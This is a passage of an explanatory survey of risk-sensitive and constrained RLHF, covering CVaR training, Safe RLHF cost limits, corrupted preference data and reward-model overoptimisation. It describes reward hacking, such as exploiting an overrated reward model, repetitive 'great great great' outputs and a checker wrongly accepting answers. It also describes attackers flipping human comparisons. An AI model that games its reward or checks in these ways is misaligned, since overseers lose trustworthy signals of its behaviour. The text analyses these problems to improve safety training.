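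A similar objective has helped a much larger model on a different kind of task. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single problem and keeps only the best solution the model finds. In one test, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Running time of best program (microseconds) |
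|---|---|
| Entropic, β adjusted automatically | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | 1,986 |
| No training | 2,061 |

In all four rows, the model could start new attempts from its earlier solutions. When it had to start from scratch each time, even the best objective reached only 5,274 microseconds, so reusing solutions mattered more than the choice of objective. The table compares individual runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a larger β may stop the model from exploring promising ideas that still earn little reward.

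Risk-seeking training suits maths practice because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. It also needs a reliable way to recognise a success. If a model never solves a problem but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers, the model still has a 63% chance of earning the full reward in 100 tries. A patient who asks a chatbot one question and can't tell whether the answer is right depends on pass@1, however high pass@32 may be.

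### Training on the most harmful responses

To reduce harmful responses, Chaudhary and colleagues instead train on the worst attempts. Their method starts as ordinary RLHF, using every response in each batch, then gradually drops the responses with the highest returns until only the worst fraction α remains. Greenberg and colleagues proposed this gradual start as a remedy for blindness to success.

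The models had to continue hostile film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the hardest prompts, and higher is better.

| Task | Model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J (6 billion) | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Online comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
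| Other toxic text | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity results are the most reliable because they varied little across three training runs. Scores for film reviews varied much more, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data. The risk-averse models wrote slightly less fluent text by a standard measure.

These scores measure how a model handles the worst prompts, not how often it gives a terrible answer to an ordinary one. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) target such answers by applying CVaR to the possible responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. They also train one model for many levels of α, so an operator can choose the level when using it. The table shows their results on a test for harmful responses, where higher scores mean less harm.

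| Model trained for | CVaR at 20% | CVaR at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| α = 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Several levels, with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training to reduce nearly average harm left a much worse tail, while training to reduce harm in the worst tenth did no worse at the 80% level. But the score measures only harm, so the table doesn't show whether the cautious models became less helpful. These results come from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also tested models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters, so the evidence for CVaR fine-tuning comes from models much smaller than the largest in use.

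As in other uses of CVaR, very rare harms are hard to train against because few sampled responses contain them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes sampling bad responses more often, so that the model has more examples from which to learn to avoid them.

### Safe RLHF and its average limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced a separate limit on harm. They collect two sets of comparisons, one about which response is more helpful and one about which is more harmful. The first trains a reward model and the second a cost model. The language model then maximises

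E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

where c is the cost model's score. A Lagrange multiplier rises when average harm is above the limit, as in other constrained problems. This spares the designer from fixing in advance how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. The price is a third model to train, with *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) pointing to the high memory and computing costs.

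The limit on average cost is weak because costs can be negative, which lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is 0, and a model gives 95 very safe answers with a cost of −1 each and 5 dangerous ones with a cost of 15 each. The average cost is (−95 + 75)/100 = −0.2, so the model meets the limit, even though the safe answers don't help the people who received dangerous advice.

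Later work tightens the limit in two ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a test designed to ensure with high confidence that it does. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, requiring that the new model exceed any given level of harm no more often than a reference model does. The paper reports fewer safety problems than with Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. But if the reference model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers, the rule allows the new model to do so just as often.

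Even a low rate of dangerous answers can harm many people. If a service gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300,000 answers, none of them dangerous, to show that the rate is no higher than this.

### Wrong and outdated preferences

All these methods rely on human comparisons, which can be careless or malicious. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, show why bad comparisons matter more for a risk-averse agent. CVaR gives bad outcomes extra weight, so at α = 20% an error in the reward for a bad outcome can count up to five times as much as it would for a risk-neutral agent.

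In their setting, an agent completes K runs, and a person compares each run with the same reference run. An attacker may reverse up to C of the answers. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it knows little, because a false answer there would distort the reward estimate most. Leaving out factors that do not depend on K, C or α, its total shortfall from the best policy is at most about

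√(K/α) + C/α

Lowering α from 100% to 20% multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the term for false answers by 5.

In simulations with 6,000 runs, 20 false answers and α = 20%, the average shortfall was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that weighted all comparisons equally had a shortfall of more than 5,300 under each attack. An algorithm that did not account for attacks sometimes had a smaller shortfall than either, but with 80 false answers, the range that was supposed to contain the true reward failed to do so at some point in every trial. The simulated problem had only nine possible choices and four final outcomes, so these figures are not direct evidence about language models.

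The guarantee also depends on C being small. If people's preferences change permanently, the old comparisons no longer reflect them, and the number of misleading answers can grow with K. The designer then has to collect new comparisons and give the old ones less weight, as in any drifting environment.

### The reward model as a wrong model

Even honest, up-to-date comparisons cover only a tiny share of possible responses. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. This is the same problem as with the insulin dose that looked best because only two patients had tried it.

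The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage from errors in the reward scores. In theory, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/w), where r is the response's score and w is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With w = 1, overrating a response by 3 points multiplies its probability relative to an accurately scored response by about 20. With w = 0.5, the factor is about 400.

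A model could crudely raise its score by answering a hostile film review with "great great great". Chaudhary and colleagues checked for this kind of repetition and found none. Liu and colleagues warn that training against a learned score may produce superficial improvements, so they also used a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge safety. It chose their model over the untrained one in every comparison on the harm test. This is useful evidence against simple exploitation, but Gemma may make some of the same mistakes as the model that produced the learned score.

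CVaR does not solve this problem, because a harmful response that the reward model overrates never appears among the worst tenth. Safe RLHF has the same weakness if its cost model fails to detect the harm. The uncertainty here is epistemic, so the robust objective fits better, which means training several reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well and maximising the lowest of their scores. Ni and Lai's algorithm instead plans with the most favourable reward function that fits the data. That helps an agent explore while people keep correcting it, but it would be a poor rule for a model about to be released to the public. Taking the lowest score also fails if all the reward models overrate the same response. Only new human judgments of what the trained model writes can then reveal the error.
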